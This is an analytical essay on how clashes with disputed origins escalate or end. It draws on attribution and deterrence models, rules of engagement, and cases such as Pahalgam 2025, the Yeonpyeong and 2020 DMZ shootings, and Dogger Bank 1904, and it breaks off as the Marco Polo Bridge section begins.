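Several of the model's assumptions fit border clashes well. States misread each other, their soldiers act without orders, and governments cannot see what the other side's commanders believed. Many governments also prefer peace to an exchange of fire, as long as the other side does too. A government that wants the fighting, as Moscow did at Mainila, is one of the model's bad groups, and an attempt at peace with it will fail however the shooting began.

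The assumption of short memory fits states less well because they keep archives, although each side's records mostly show what its own people saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend the assumption by noting that people with access to history books still disagree about who started a conflict. If the model assumes full records instead, conflict becomes a lasting trap rather than a cycle.

In the basic model, a hostile act cannot look peaceful, and its consequences never get worse. In real conflicts, attackers disguise their preparations and exchanges of fire kill people. After the mortar attack, six deaths had changed what Westland's public would accept, even if its leaders had privately begun to suspect a mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend the model to include disguised hostility and escalation within a conflict, and find that cycles of conflict can still occur.

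Another weakness of the model is the assumption that leaders know the error rate exactly and that errors in one period do not affect the next. In a crisis, tired crews on high alert probably make more errors than usual. A rational leader would then treat each hostile signal as weaker evidence, but a leader who relied on the peacetime error rate would be too suspicious.

Historical support for the model is thin. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars from 1851. The last and worst began in 1948 and ended in 1957 with a power-sharing agreement that hard-line leaders helped to negotiate. The stop-and-start pattern resembles the model's cycles. But Jonathan Hartlyn, the political scientist they quote, attributes the settlement partly to the parties' shared horror at the violence. That horror would give leaders a reason to stop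 even if they had not changed their minds about who was to blame. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write that the mechanism still needs serious empirical testing.

One study found that people in Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian nationalist radio voted more often for extreme Croatian nationalists, which suggests that perceived hostility provokes hostility in return. The study measured votes and graffiti rather than shooting, and the broadcasts really were nationalist, so it does not show that mistakes start spirals of violence.

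The most doubtful assumption for a clash under standing orders is that somebody makes a fresh decision in every period. The sixth leader ends the spiral by noticing that a mistake has become the more likely explanation and choosing to act differently. The orders at the two posts did not allow that choice. Further exchanges of fire between the posts do not bring peace closer unless someone with the authority to suspend the orders learns of them.

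## When should a state retaliate if it is unsure who attacked?

The sergeant in the border clash knew which bank the flash had come from. A government may have several suspects when its computers go down or gunmen in civilian clothes kill its citizens. It also usually has days to decide, rather than seconds.

Suppose a reprisal against the guilty party gains the government b, compared with doing nothing, while a reprisal against an innocent party costs it c. If q is the probability that the suspect is guilty, a reprisal is worth qb − (1 − q)c on average. That beats doing nothing when

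q > c / (b + c).

If hitting the wrong party does as much harm as hitting the right one does good, the government only has to be more than 50 per cent sure who attacked before it acts. If the harm is three times as great as the good, the government should be more than 75 per cent sure.

Retaliating against the guilty state might interrupt an attack, discourage the next one or satisfy an angry public. The harm from striking an innocent state includes making a new enemy. Ministers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to strike, because they may weigh these outcomes differently. If the suspect has nuclear weapons, a strike does more harm if the suspect is innocent and less good if it is guilty, because it can hit back just as hard in either case.

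### Why a good alarm is often wrong

Suppose a monitoring system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of harmless cases, and one case in a hundred is an attack. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are attacks, and they set off 95 alarms. The 9,900 harmless cases set off 198 false alarms. So only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are real. An official who hears that the system detects 95 per cent of attacks could easily think an alarm means an attack is almost certain.

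A second alarm from an independent system with the same error rates would raise the figure to about 96 per cent. But two systems that read the same faulty sensor are not independent, so the second alarm would add very little.

The answer also depends on how common attacks are. If one case in ten were an attack, a single alarm would be right 84 per cent of the time. Governments expect more attacks in a crisis, so they will believe an alarm that they would have doubted in a quiet month. This is often justified, but a crisis can also lead them to suspect the wrong party.

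In 1998 the US Department of Defense found that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the Solar Sunrise investigators at first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

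Baliga and colleagues use "misidentification" for cases where a defender blames the wrong party for a real attack. They distinguish it from a false alarm. In 2018, for example, the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. A defender can also miss an attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers.

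### How one suspect gives cover to the others

The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom has an opportunity to attack at any time. The defender sees a signal that may mislead it in any of these ways, estimates how likely it is that each suspect attacked, and applies the threshold above. Each attacker weighs what it would gain from attacking against how much the attack would raise its risk of punishment.

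Suppose Eastland faces hackers from Westland and from a third state, Northland. One piece of code turns up three times as often in Northland's attacks as in Westland's. If both states attack equally often, an attack containing the code is 75 per cent likely to have come from Northland. Eastland retaliates when it is at least 70 per cent sure who attacked, so it retaliates against Northland. If Westland then doubles its attacks, the probability falls to 60 per cent and Eastland holds back. Northland can now attack more freely, although neither its abilities nor Eastland's forensics have changed.

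The attacks do not multiply without limit, because suspicion is relative. If both states doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and face no less punishment, so the model always settles at a single level of attacks. The practical worry is that a defender who watches only its worst enemy lets other states attack more safely. Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that if Americans blame Russia for every intrusion, China or even France can hack them at little risk.

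An attacker may also pose as another state. In a model by Baliga and colleagues where one attacker can do this, it prefers to imitate states that are aggressive and states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Easily identified states are useful to imitate because, if a state's attacks nearly always carry its own code, a defender who finds that code will look no further. American officials believe that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

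### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better attribution helps a government hit the right target, but it does not always discourage attacks. Baliga and colleagues show this with an example in which the United States faces North Korea and retaliates only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that North Korea attacked.

An alarm sounds in three quarters of periods with an attack and one quarter of periods without one. If North Korea attacks in 100 of 400 periods, there will be 75 true alarms and 75 false ones. Half of all alarms are then true, which is just enough to justify a reprisal.

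American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. Of the 75 true alarms, 25 now come with the snippet and 50 without. Only 50 of the 125 alarms without the snippet are true, or 40 per cent, so the United States would stop retaliating when the snippet is missing. North Korea is now certain to be punished for a quarter of its attacks, but in this example that is not enough to deter it. Its attack rate rises from a quarter to a third, at which point an alarm without the snippet is again as likely to be true as false.

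Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the new detections point to the wrong state. In another invented example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, attacks that look Saudi are always Saudi, and attacks that look Israeli are Israeli 76 per cent of the time, so Iran retaliates against both. It then learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so an attack that looks Israeli is now only 62 per cent likely to be Israeli. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and both states attack whenever they can.

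In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify. Other improvements can weaken deterrence, but not if the defender keeps them secret, because the harm depends on attackers knowing what the defender can detect.

### Promising to retaliate in advance

Retaliation cannot prevent an attack that has already happened. A government that waits until then to decide will ignore the attacks that a firm promise to retaliate might have deterred, and will retaliate too rarely. In the model, if the defender can commit to a policy in advance, each suspect attacks no more often than it otherwise would, and usually less often. The defender might commit by publishing a doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it or, at the extreme, by using a program that retaliates automatically.

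The best advance commitment does not call for a harsher response to every signal. In one of the paper's examples, the defender may see either a weak or a strong signal of attack. If it decides only after seeing the signal, it retaliates half the time in either case. If it makes the best commitment in advance, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one. The firmer response to strong signals makes attacks rarer, so a weak signal is more likely to be a false alarm.

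Baliga and colleagues use this reasoning against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal, in *Cyber War*, to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. Under that rule, the Abu Dhabi servers would have been enough evidence to assign blame. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that advertising the power to retaliate can deter an attacker, but in one equilibrium of their model it lures the attacker into attacking more.

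A public promise also changes a government's later decision. If breaking it loses the government credibility worth r, doing nothing is worth −r instead of zero, and the threshold falls to (c − r) / (b + c). With b at 1 and c at 3, the government originally needed to be 75 per cent sure. If r is 1, it will strike at 50 per cent. That pressure makes the promise believable, but it also makes a mistaken reprisal more likely if the promise covers doubtful cases.

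The model is limited as a guide to war between states because it ends with the defender's reprisal and leaves out any response to it. This helps explain why adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always improves deterrence in the paper, a result that would be risky to rely on against a nuclear power. The model also assumes that attackers gain nothing when the defender punishes someone else. A terrorist group might want a neighbouring state to be punished, so a threat to retaliate against that state could encourage the group to attack. The real incidents in the paper illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it operates.

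### Pahalgam and the four days of May

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India and Pakistan disagreed about who had sent the gunmen, not about whether an attack had taken place.

The Resistance Front (TRF) claimed responsibility. India regards it as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. *India warns Pak on Op Sindoor anniversary, says ‘right to defend’ absolute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes an Indian foreign ministry spokesman who calls cross-border terrorism an instrument of Pakistani state policy. *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026), which draws on Indian officials' recollections, reports that intelligence traced the attackers to Pakistan.

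Pakistan denied involvement. Its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, offered to take part in a neutral investigation, but India did not accept. Both an innocent government and a guilty one that expected a refusal would have reason to make such an offer. TRF withdrew its claim within days and blamed hackers for it.

India struck on 7 May, fifteen days after the attack, and said it had hit terrorist bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians, and Sharif called them an act of war. The two sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles until 10 May, when senior officers agreed to stop.

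India and Pakistan also disagreed about who started the last exchange. Rising Kashmir's *Any future act of terror will be considered an act of war* gives the Indian version, in which India struck four Pakistani airbases early on 10 May in response to a Pakistani attack on 26 places in India. Pakistan said its own operation that morning was a response to the strikes on its bases.

India may have been right about the group and still unsure whether anyone in the Pakistani government had ordered the killings. The public evidence does not settle whether anyone did. Whether the strikes passed the threshold therefore depends partly on whether a state should be held responsible for a group that operates from its territory without its orders.

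### What India promised and what it has done since

On the day the fighting stopped, unnamed officials announced that India would regard any future terrorist attack on its territory as an "act of war". The Week's *India follows its defence diplomatic strategy Union Minister Pralhad Joshi* (2025) reports that a minister confirmed the decision on the record a day later. Taken literally, this wording does not require India to identify who was responsible. But The Week's *Any future terror act will be considered 'act of war' against India* (2025) describes the decision as a warning about terrorists linked to Pakistan, and IISS's *India’s hardening policies towards terrorism and Pakistan* (2025) describes it as covering another "Pakistan-based" attack. Under these narrower readings, India would first have to establish where an attack came from.

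The promise may still not address who ordered the attack. Republic World's *An Operation That Redefined India's Security Doctrine* (2026), a celebratory commentary, praises the promise for deliberately blurring the line between terrorist groups and the states that shelter them. This gives Pakistan a reason to restrain such groups, but it also means that a group Pakistan cannot control, or one that wants a war, could trigger India's response.

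The first big test came on 10 November 2025, when a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least 11 people. Early suspicion fell mainly on Jaish-e-Mohammed, another group based in Pakistan, according to Newsbomb's *«Έκρηξη στο Δελχί»*. The next day a suicide bomber killed 12 people outside a court in Islamabad. Sharif blamed groups backed by India, but India denied the accusation.

Indian investigators spent six months on the Delhi case and then blamed an organisation other than Jaish-e-Mohammed. *Al-Qaida offshoot terror module behind Red Fort blast, NIA tells court* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that they charged ten people, several of them doctors, with links to Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind, an offshoot of al-Qaida's South Asian branch. A special court accepted the charges in August 2026 (Singh, *Red Fort blast*, 2026) but has not yet tried the case. If the investigators are right,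 a quick reprisal against Jaish-e-Mohammed would have hit the wrong group.

India's documented response to the Delhi bomb is this prosecution. In October 2026, its defence minister was still saying that a future attack from Pakistan would bring an even stronger response, according to The New Indian Express' *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response* (2026).

Smaller attacks have continued in Kashmir. Kakkar (2026), in *India*, blames Lashkar-e-Taiba and TRF for the killing of a police head constable in July 2026 and a shooting that wounded three paramilitary policemen on 11 November. Indian forces answered the November shooting with searches inside Kashmir and killed both suspected gunmen within a week. These attacks were attributed to the group blamed for Pahalgam but were much smaller, while the charges over the large Delhi bomb did not attribute it to that group.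 India may therefore be applying conditions about scale and attribution that the original announcement left out, although a handful of cases cannot establish a policy.

It is also unclear whether the promise has deterred anyone. Kakkar counts four deaths among the security forces in Jammu and Kashmir by late November 2026, against 16 in the same period of 2025. But the yearly figure fell from 56 in 2020 to 45 in 2021, long before the promise, and Kakkar attributes the decline to arrests, property seizures and the collapse of local recruitment.

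A claim of responsibility is an especially poor trigger for a reprisal because it is so easy to make. Hindustan Times' *Terror in J&K* (2026), an opinion article, warns that if India responds to every new claim, militants can make each change of name look like an escalation. TRF's withdrawn claim shows that such a statement may do little to establish who attacked.

Unlike the orders at the two border posts, India's promise leaves the decision to retaliate to the cabinet, so experience since May 2025 is little evidence of how automatic retaliation would work. It does show that time to investigate is valuable. The Delhi bomb had already gone off, so waiting for the investigators did not leave anyone under fire, but a sergeant facing a machine gun cannot wait six months to find out who started it.

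## Which rules keep fire going once it has begun, and what ends it?

Long before he saw the flash, the sergeant in the border clash had orders to return fire and to stop when the other post stopped. A continuation rule for a small unit has a trigger, a limit on force, someone with the power to halt the fire, and a stop condition. Armies combine these parts in different ways, and some combinations cannot end a clash without outside help.

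The trigger is often an attack or a sign that one is imminent, but it can also be fire that crosses a boundary. Jung (2010) reported in August that South Korean artillery would now fire back if North Korean shells landed south of the disputed sea border. The trigger can also be the opponent's identity. Once senior US officials have declared a force hostile, American units may attack it without waiting for it to act. The US military lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), which reprints the unclassified text of the US rules of engagement, describes this as a shift "from conduct to status". Individual soldiers can still surrender, but the force as a whole cannot end the attack by holding its fire.

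A superior usually has the power to halt fire, but the US rules limit this power. Higher commanders can restrict a unit's weapons and tactics for a particular mission, but they cannot use those restrictions to remove the unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit. Higher commanders who want to end a clash may therefore have to order their troops out of range.

### Five stop conditions

| Fire continues until | What the unit has to know | How the rule can fail |
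|---|---|---|
| a superior orders a halt | that the order is genuine | the order comes late or never arrives |
| the enemy stops | whether the enemy has stopped | both sides have the same rule |
| the target is destroyed | what counts as the target, and whether it still works | the unit cannot see the target, or keeps adding new ones |
| the unit has fired a fixed quantity | its own count of rounds | the enemy is still attacking |
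| a time limit expires | the time | the enemy is still attacking |

A unit can follow a rule that sets a fixed quantity of fire or a time limit even if its radio is broken and it can't see the enemy. A rule that requires a reply in proportion to the attack is harder to follow, because somebody has to count the incoming rounds.

The US standing rules use a version of "until the enemy stops", authorising force in self-defence while the opponent "continues to commit hostile acts or exhibit hostile intent". They allow pursuit on the same condition. A pause in the opponent's fire may not end this authority, since a gun crew that has stopped to reload may still intend to attack. But the rules don't require fire in every case, so an American commander who suspects a mistake can stop early if the unit is safe. The orders at the Eastland and Westland posts, by contrast, made continued fire a duty.

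In the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964, American forces kept attacking after the North Vietnamese torpedo boats retreated. The destroyer *Maddox* fired 283 rounds, and the boats broke off after about twenty minutes. The destroyer briefly tried to chase them, and American jets then attacked them. Bouchard writes that the commander of the Seventh Fleet ordered a halt after the air attack. For the rest of the patrol, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer had orders to treat North Vietnamese forces as "belligerents from first detection", a looser rule for opening fire than before.

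A rule to keep firing "until the target is destroyed" leaves open what counts as the target. In *Proactive Deterrence*, the security analyst Abraham Denmark (2011) asks what a South Korean unit could attack after coming under artillery fire. It could hit the guns that fired, the batteries supporting them, their command posts, their supply lines, or the leaders who may have given the order. At some point in that list, the response becomes punishment rather than self-defence, and the two sides are unlikely to agree on where.

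### Why armies accept the risk

These rules protect troops who come under fire. They also let a unit know what its government wants when it cannot reach its superiors. The US *Operational Law Handbook* lists this second purpose first among the policy reasons for having rules of engagement. It calls for properly drafted rules and properly trained commanders, to avoid "any hesitation" over whether and how to use force.

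Soldiers, too, must be able to apply the rules under stress. Many carry a pocket card summarising them, but the handbook points out that nobody can read a card in a firefight. Soldiers instead practise with role players, who may start with insults and end with gunfire. This training should make the response fast, but a practised response is probably harder to interrupt when a situation doesn't match the exercise.

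Soldiers who have time can test an opponent's intent before they shoot. At a checkpoint, they can use signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots to slow a car, then judge the driver's intent from the reaction. According to the handbook, this is much harder on a patrol or in a convoy, where soldiers cannot prepare the site in advance. It is harder still for soldiers at a post that has already been hit by gunfire.

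Another argument for a standing order to return fire is that it deters attacks. An opponent who expects immediate return fire has less reason to hope that a distant cabinet will be too afraid to order it. But a standing order cannot deter an accident like the one with the jammed rifle.

In a 1991 article, also titled *Rules of Engagement*, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how armies can get this balance wrong. Rules that are too tight can leave forces exposed to an attack they might have stopped, and rules that are too loose may lead troops to start or widen a fight their government does not want.

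The US Navy made both kinds of error in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 the frigate *Stark* did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The written rules were only part of the problem in either case, because both captains had little time and poor information to judge what an aircraft was about to do.

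### When each side waits for the other

Suppose each post in the border clash may stop firing only after a full minute without incoming fire. Both are shooting at 02:16. At 02:17 each still hears the other firing, so each continues, and the same happens every minute after that. Both orders contain a stop condition, but neither condition can be met because each post must wait for the other to stop first.

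Something else has to end the fire. A post with 3,000 rounds that shoots 100 a minute will run out after half an hour. After a minute of silence, the other post stops too. A jammed gun, a direct hit or an order from higher command would have the same effect. But the pause may not last, because the first post might receive more ammunition and treat the other side's final burst as an attack it still has to answer.

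If just one of the orders permitted fire without requiring it, the lieutenant or the sergeant could pause for a minute to see what happened. The other post's rule would then require that post to stop, but only if it noticed the pause and accepted it as real. If its rule also allows fire in response to hostile intent, it may keep firing because it has seen reinforcements on the road.

An order to fire last creates a different problem, because only one side can fire the final shot unless both fire at the same moment. If Eastland and Westland have both promised never to leave a shot unanswered, the exchange will go on forever unless one of them breaks its promise.

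Senior commanders, like gunners, can want to have the last word. After the first fight in the Gulf of Tonkin, Admiral Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, thought the patrol had to continue. He later recalled that withdrawing would have indicated to the Communists that they had made the United States back down. The opposing government in any clash can make the same argument against withdrawing its own forces.

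One side often accepts that the other has fired last. After the 2010 shelling of Yeonpyeong Island, South Korea held an artillery exercise in response. North Korea had threatened to retaliate harshly but did nothing. Denmark considers several explanations equally plausible: pressure from China, successful deterrence, or a North Korean plan that had never included another round. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a rule worked as intended or had no effect on the outcome.

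### The arithmetic of multiplied replies

The size of each reply matters too. Suppose both posts answer every burst with three times as many rounds. A first burst of four rounds draws a reply of 12, then 36, then 108. The *n*th reply contains 4 × 3ⁿ rounds, so the tenth would take 236,196, far more than any border post keeps.

The two sides may use different multipliers. Suppose Westland answers each burst with *w* times as many rounds and Eastland with *e* times as many. If Eastland opens with *x* rounds, Westland fires *wx* and Eastland then fires *ewx*, so each full cycle multiplies Eastland's fire by *ew*. The exchange grows if *ew* is above one, stays level if it equals one, and dies out only if it is below one.

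Restraint by one side may therefore be enough to end the exchange, but matching the other side's fire may not be. If Westland always triples and Eastland matches, the bursts run 4, 12, 12, 36, 36, 108. If Eastland instead answers with a quarter of what it received, rounded down, they run 4, 12, 3, 9, 2, 6, 1, 3, and then stop. Westland fires 30 of those 40 rounds and Eastland 10, a ratio that Eastland's government has to be willing to explain to its own public.

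A cap on the size of each burst limits escalation but does not necessarily end the fire. If each side fires back three times as many rounds as it received, up to a maximum of 30, the bursts go from 4 to 12 to 30 and stay there. A limit of one reply to each incident would end the exchange if both sides agreed on what counted as one incident.

Counting errors can push the product of the two sides' multipliers above one even when each side means only to match the other's fire. If each overcounts incoming rounds by 20 per cent, each multiplier is 1.2 and the product is 1.44. Such errors are easy to make. A South Korean official said of the Yeonpyeong shelling that over a hundred shells had landed in different places and that the military could not tell at first how many.

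These calculations show what would happen if everyone followed a rule. They leave out casualties, available weapons and the chance that an officer will reconsider, so they poorly predict what a real army will do.

### South Korea's rules after Yeonpyeong

Rhee Sang-woo, who chaired a presidential committee on defence reform, describes South Korea's older, more restrictive rules in *South Korea's Military Reform In the Aftermath of the Cheonan Incident*. For sixty years the doctrine was to repel an attack and restore the previous situation. The rules did not allow retaliation if North Korean forces crossed the border but did not fire on South Korean targets.

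Pressure to loosen the rules grew during 2010. In March the South Korean warship *Cheonan* exploded and sank, killing 46 sailors. Denmark counts the sinking among North Korea's attacks. In August the North fired nearly 120 shells towards the sea border, and some fell on the southern side. South Korea sent warnings over a naval hotline but did not shoot back. Critics faulted the military for its weak response, and the rule on returning artillery fire followed.

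On 23 November North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing two marines and two civilians. The North said it was retaliating for South Korean shells fired into disputed waters, so the two governments disagreed about where the fight began. Jung (2010), in *Military under fire for passive responses*, reported that the North fired about 150 shells in the first twelve minutes and another 20 after a pause. South Korean marines took cover, regrouped and began returning fire 13 minutes after the first shell, firing 80 shells in all.

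The defence minister, Kim Tae-young, told his critics that the rules called for a response more than twice as strong as the attack, which would have meant over 340 shells. But some of the marines' howitzers were elsewhere for an exercise, and the guns they had could not target the North Korean artillery directly, so they fired at barracks and other buildings. When a former defence minister asked why fighter jets had not struck the North Korean guns, Kim said he had feared a full-scale war. The position of the guns and Kim's judgement about escalation influenced the response that day more than the multiplier in the rules did.

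The government concluded that the response had been too slow and too weak. Within a week the defence ministry was planning to let troops set the strength of a counterattack according to the damage and the threat, UPI (2010) reported. The next minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told reporters that South Korea would continue its counterattacks "until the North surrenders", according to The Korea Times (2010). Taken literally, this means that a reply to a border incident would end only when the enemy surrendered. Kim thought an all-out war unlikely because North Korea's economy was too weak to support one.

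Kim Kwan-jin also separated self-defence from the rules of engagement, which South Korea shared with the US forces there and which mainly aimed to keep skirmishes small. According to Daily NK's *New Minister of Defense Willing to Use Fighters*, he said at his confirmation hearing that the rules applied to accidental clashes, but that South Korea could punish an enemy that attacked first. To apply this distinction, a commander must know whether the first shot was an accident and which side fired it. In a first-shot dispute, the commander doesn't know and has to guess whether to respond with restraint or punishment.

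In March 2011 President Lee Myung-bak approved a defence plan based on "proactive deterrence", which called for prompt and disproportionate retaliation. The government signalled that it would tolerate some accidents for the sake of vigilance. Denmark doubted that the plan would deter small attacks, of which he counted 221 since 1953, because South Korea still had far more to lose from a war than the North did. He also warned that junior officers with more freedom to fire could hit a North Korean unit that was not about to attack, and that Pyongyang would then see an offensive. The looser rules had already put civilian aircraft at risk. In June 2011 South Korean marines fired at an Asiana airliner after mistaking it for a North Korean plane, but they missed.

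Later governments kept the emphasis on speed. In 2013 President Park Geun-hye told the military to strike back without waiting for approval from the top, according to The Japan Times' *Yeonpyeong attack raised South Korea's resolve* (2013). A text published by South Korea's Ministry of National Defense shows that in 2024 another defence minister told marines to respond "swiftly, powerfully, and decisively" and then report the outcome. In *Seoul risks losing moral high ground with tit-for-tat retaliation to North Korea*, the retired general Chun In-bum objects to the drift towards punishment. He argues that the rules allow self-defence but not revenge, and that South Korea needs to respect the difference if it wants international support.

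The United Nations Command, the US-led body that oversees the 1953 armistice, applies a stricter standard than South Korea's. According to Yang's *Will Every Issue Become a Dispute Over 'North Korea-Originated Response'?*, the Command expects a reply with the same kind of weapon and the same number of rounds, while South Korean guidance in 2012 referred to up to ten times the force. A South Korean unit could therefore follow its own army's instructions and still break the armistice.

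### The guard-post shooting of 3 May 2020

At 7:41 in the morning on 3 May 2020, bullets from a North Korean post hit the outer wall of a South Korean guard post in the Demilitarized Zone, the buffer strip between the two Koreas. The South Korean commander sounded the alarm, and within four minutes everyone was at battle stations. His deputy found three bullet marks at 7:51, and a fourth turned up at 8:05.

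Yang reconstructed the response from military officials' accounts. At 7:56 the battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered the post to return fire. From 8:01 the crew tried to fire a K-6 heavy machine gun by remote control, which would have let them stay under cover, but it did not work. They gave up after three attempts to fix it, and the military later found that the firing pin had broken. The reports of a failed remote-controlled gun are therefore well supported, although people, not the system, chose the target and ordered the shot.

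At 8:13 the regimental commander, watching by video, ordered the crew to use a lighter machine gun, and they fired 15 rounds at the lower part of the North Korean post. This first reply came 32 minutes after the bullets struck. The broken gun accounts for at most 12 of those minutes, the time between the first attempt to fire it and the first shot from the lighter gun. At 8:18 the division commander ordered another 15 rounds from a hand-operated K-6.

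South Korea thus answered four known rounds with 30, or seven and a half times as many. The count of four was uncertain, since soldiers in the post had heard three shots and the military suspected that a twin-barrelled gun had fired more than four rounds. If North Korea had replied in the same proportion, it would have fired 225 rounds, but it did not shoot again and the exchange ended.

The South Korean fire was slower and more deliberate than the phrase "act first, report later" suggests. Three officers at three levels gave orders, and each had time to hear what the post had found, though none could hear from the North. At 9:35 South Korea sent a message over the military hotline asking for an explanation but received none.

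South Korean officials soon said they thought the North Korean fire was accidental, and the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, agreed. According to the Korea Times (2020), the officials reasoned that there was thick fog, the North Koreans were changing the guard and would have been checking their weapons, and people were farming nearby. The North Korean posts were also 1.5 to 1.9 kilometres away, when visibility was less than one kilometre. The four bullets did hit within a metre or two of one another, just below an observation window, which might suggest careful aim. But accidental fire from a gun kept trained on the opposite post could produce the same cluster.

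The United Nations Command (2020) reported on 26 May that it could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired intentionally. It concluded that both sides had violated the armistice, the North by firing four rounds and the South by shooting back. The South Korean military cooperated with the inquiry. North Korea acknowledged a request for information but gave no formal answer.

South Korea's defence ministry regretted that the U.N. Command had found both Koreas in breach of the truce without investigating the North, and said its own troops had followed their response manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. probe finds both Koreas violated truce in gunfire exchange*. The troops could have followed the manual and still breached the truce, because firing across the line was a breach whatever the reason. The investigators therefore did not need to establish either side's intent.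 The ministry later described the event in harsher terms. Its *2020 Defence White Paper* calls the North Korean fire a "provocation", but that passage gives no new public evidence about intent.

South Korean soldiers have also fired towards the North by accident. *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that a soldier at a guard post fired one round from a K-6 machine gun on 23 April 2025, and that the military told the North by broadcast that it was a mistake. Another K-6 went off during an inspection on 28 May. The unit again made an immediate broadcast, and the military saw no unusual movement in the North, according to Financial News (2025).

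NK News describes an earlier accident in which a South Korean unit fired four rounds, the same number that hit the guard post in 2020, and immediately announced that the shots were unintentional. The bullets landed well short of North Korean territory, so the North Koreans had no damage to explain and might have stayed quiet even without the announcement.

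## What happened after clashes whose origin was disputed?

Nobody died in the Korean guard-post shooting of 2020, and the firing stopped the same morning. Other clashes with a disputed start have led to an inquiry, to air strikes and to an eight-year war. Useful points of comparison are what people knew at the time, which orders kept the firing or the reinforcement going, who could have stopped either, and what investigators found later.

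A disputed clash may lead to wider fighting by accident, as a pretext or by choice. In an accident, the fighting spreads without either government deciding to escalate. The clash is a pretext if a government uses it to start a war it already wanted. A government makes a choice if it could have stopped but decides to fight because of the clash, perhaps relying on a false report.

### Dogger Bank, 1904

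In October 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia sent its Baltic fleet around the world to join the fighting. Russian agents had warned the commander, Vice-Admiral Rozhestvensky, that torpedo boats might attack him in European waters, and he had no way to check the warnings. An international commission later reconstructed what followed, and the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905) reprints its report.

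On the evening of 21 October the transport *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish ship and several other vessels. It then radioed that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". Rozhestvensky, about 50 miles ahead, calculated that the boats could reach him at around one in the morning.

Around that time his division came upon a fleet of about thirty British trawlers. One of them fired a green rocket to signal to the others how to trawl, which alarmed the Russian officers. Lookouts then saw a vessel without lights and took it for a torpedo boat. Rozhestvensky ordered his ships to open fire.

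Rozhestvensky's standing orders also allowed the officer on watch to fire without asking permission if an attack from ahead was evident and imminent. Most of the commissioners thought this reasonable in wartime. The rule for choosing targets worked less well. Ships were to fire at whatever the admiral's searchlight pointed to, but every ship was sweeping the sea with its own searchlight, so crews could easily confuse the beams. When Rozhestvensky recognised a trawler, he tilted his light into the sky and signalled his ships not to fire on the trawlers. By then his lookouts had found another suspicious vessel on the other side, and the firing continued.

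In the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, Russian warships fired on British trawlers for ten to twelve minutes, although the trawlers never attacked. The Russians killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank one boat. They also hit their own cruiser *Aurora*. Admiral Rozhestvensky ordered a ceasefire after another Russian cruiser signalled its identification number.

Another division of the fleet had passed the same trawlers a little earlier, under the same standing orders. Its admiral lit up the nearest boats, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. Rozhestvensky was expecting torpedo boats at that hour and believed he saw one. The orders therefore permitted the mistake without making it inevitable.

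Within five weeks, Russia and Britain, which was allied to Japan, agreed on an inquiry. Most of the commissioners found that there had been no torpedo boats and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. They suggested that the first target may have been the *Aurora*. The Russian commissioner disagreed and maintained that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent.

The inquiry ended the quarrel without full agreement on the facts. A February 1905 press cable, Papers Past's *North Sea Commission*, reports that Russia still considered the firing justified but offered to compensate the victims. The commissioners also made it easier for Russia to back down by adding that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or humanity. The shooting was an accident, and both governments chose not to let it become a war. It helped that the Russian ships had sailed on, so British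 and Russian forces were not firing at each other during the talks.

### Marco Polo Bridge, 1937

Japan had already taken Manchuria from China and kept troops near Beijing, then called Peiping. At about 10:40 on the night of 7 July 1937, somebody fired two shots towards a Japanese company training near the Marco Polo Bridge. Nobody has established who fired them. A roll call then showed that a private was missing.

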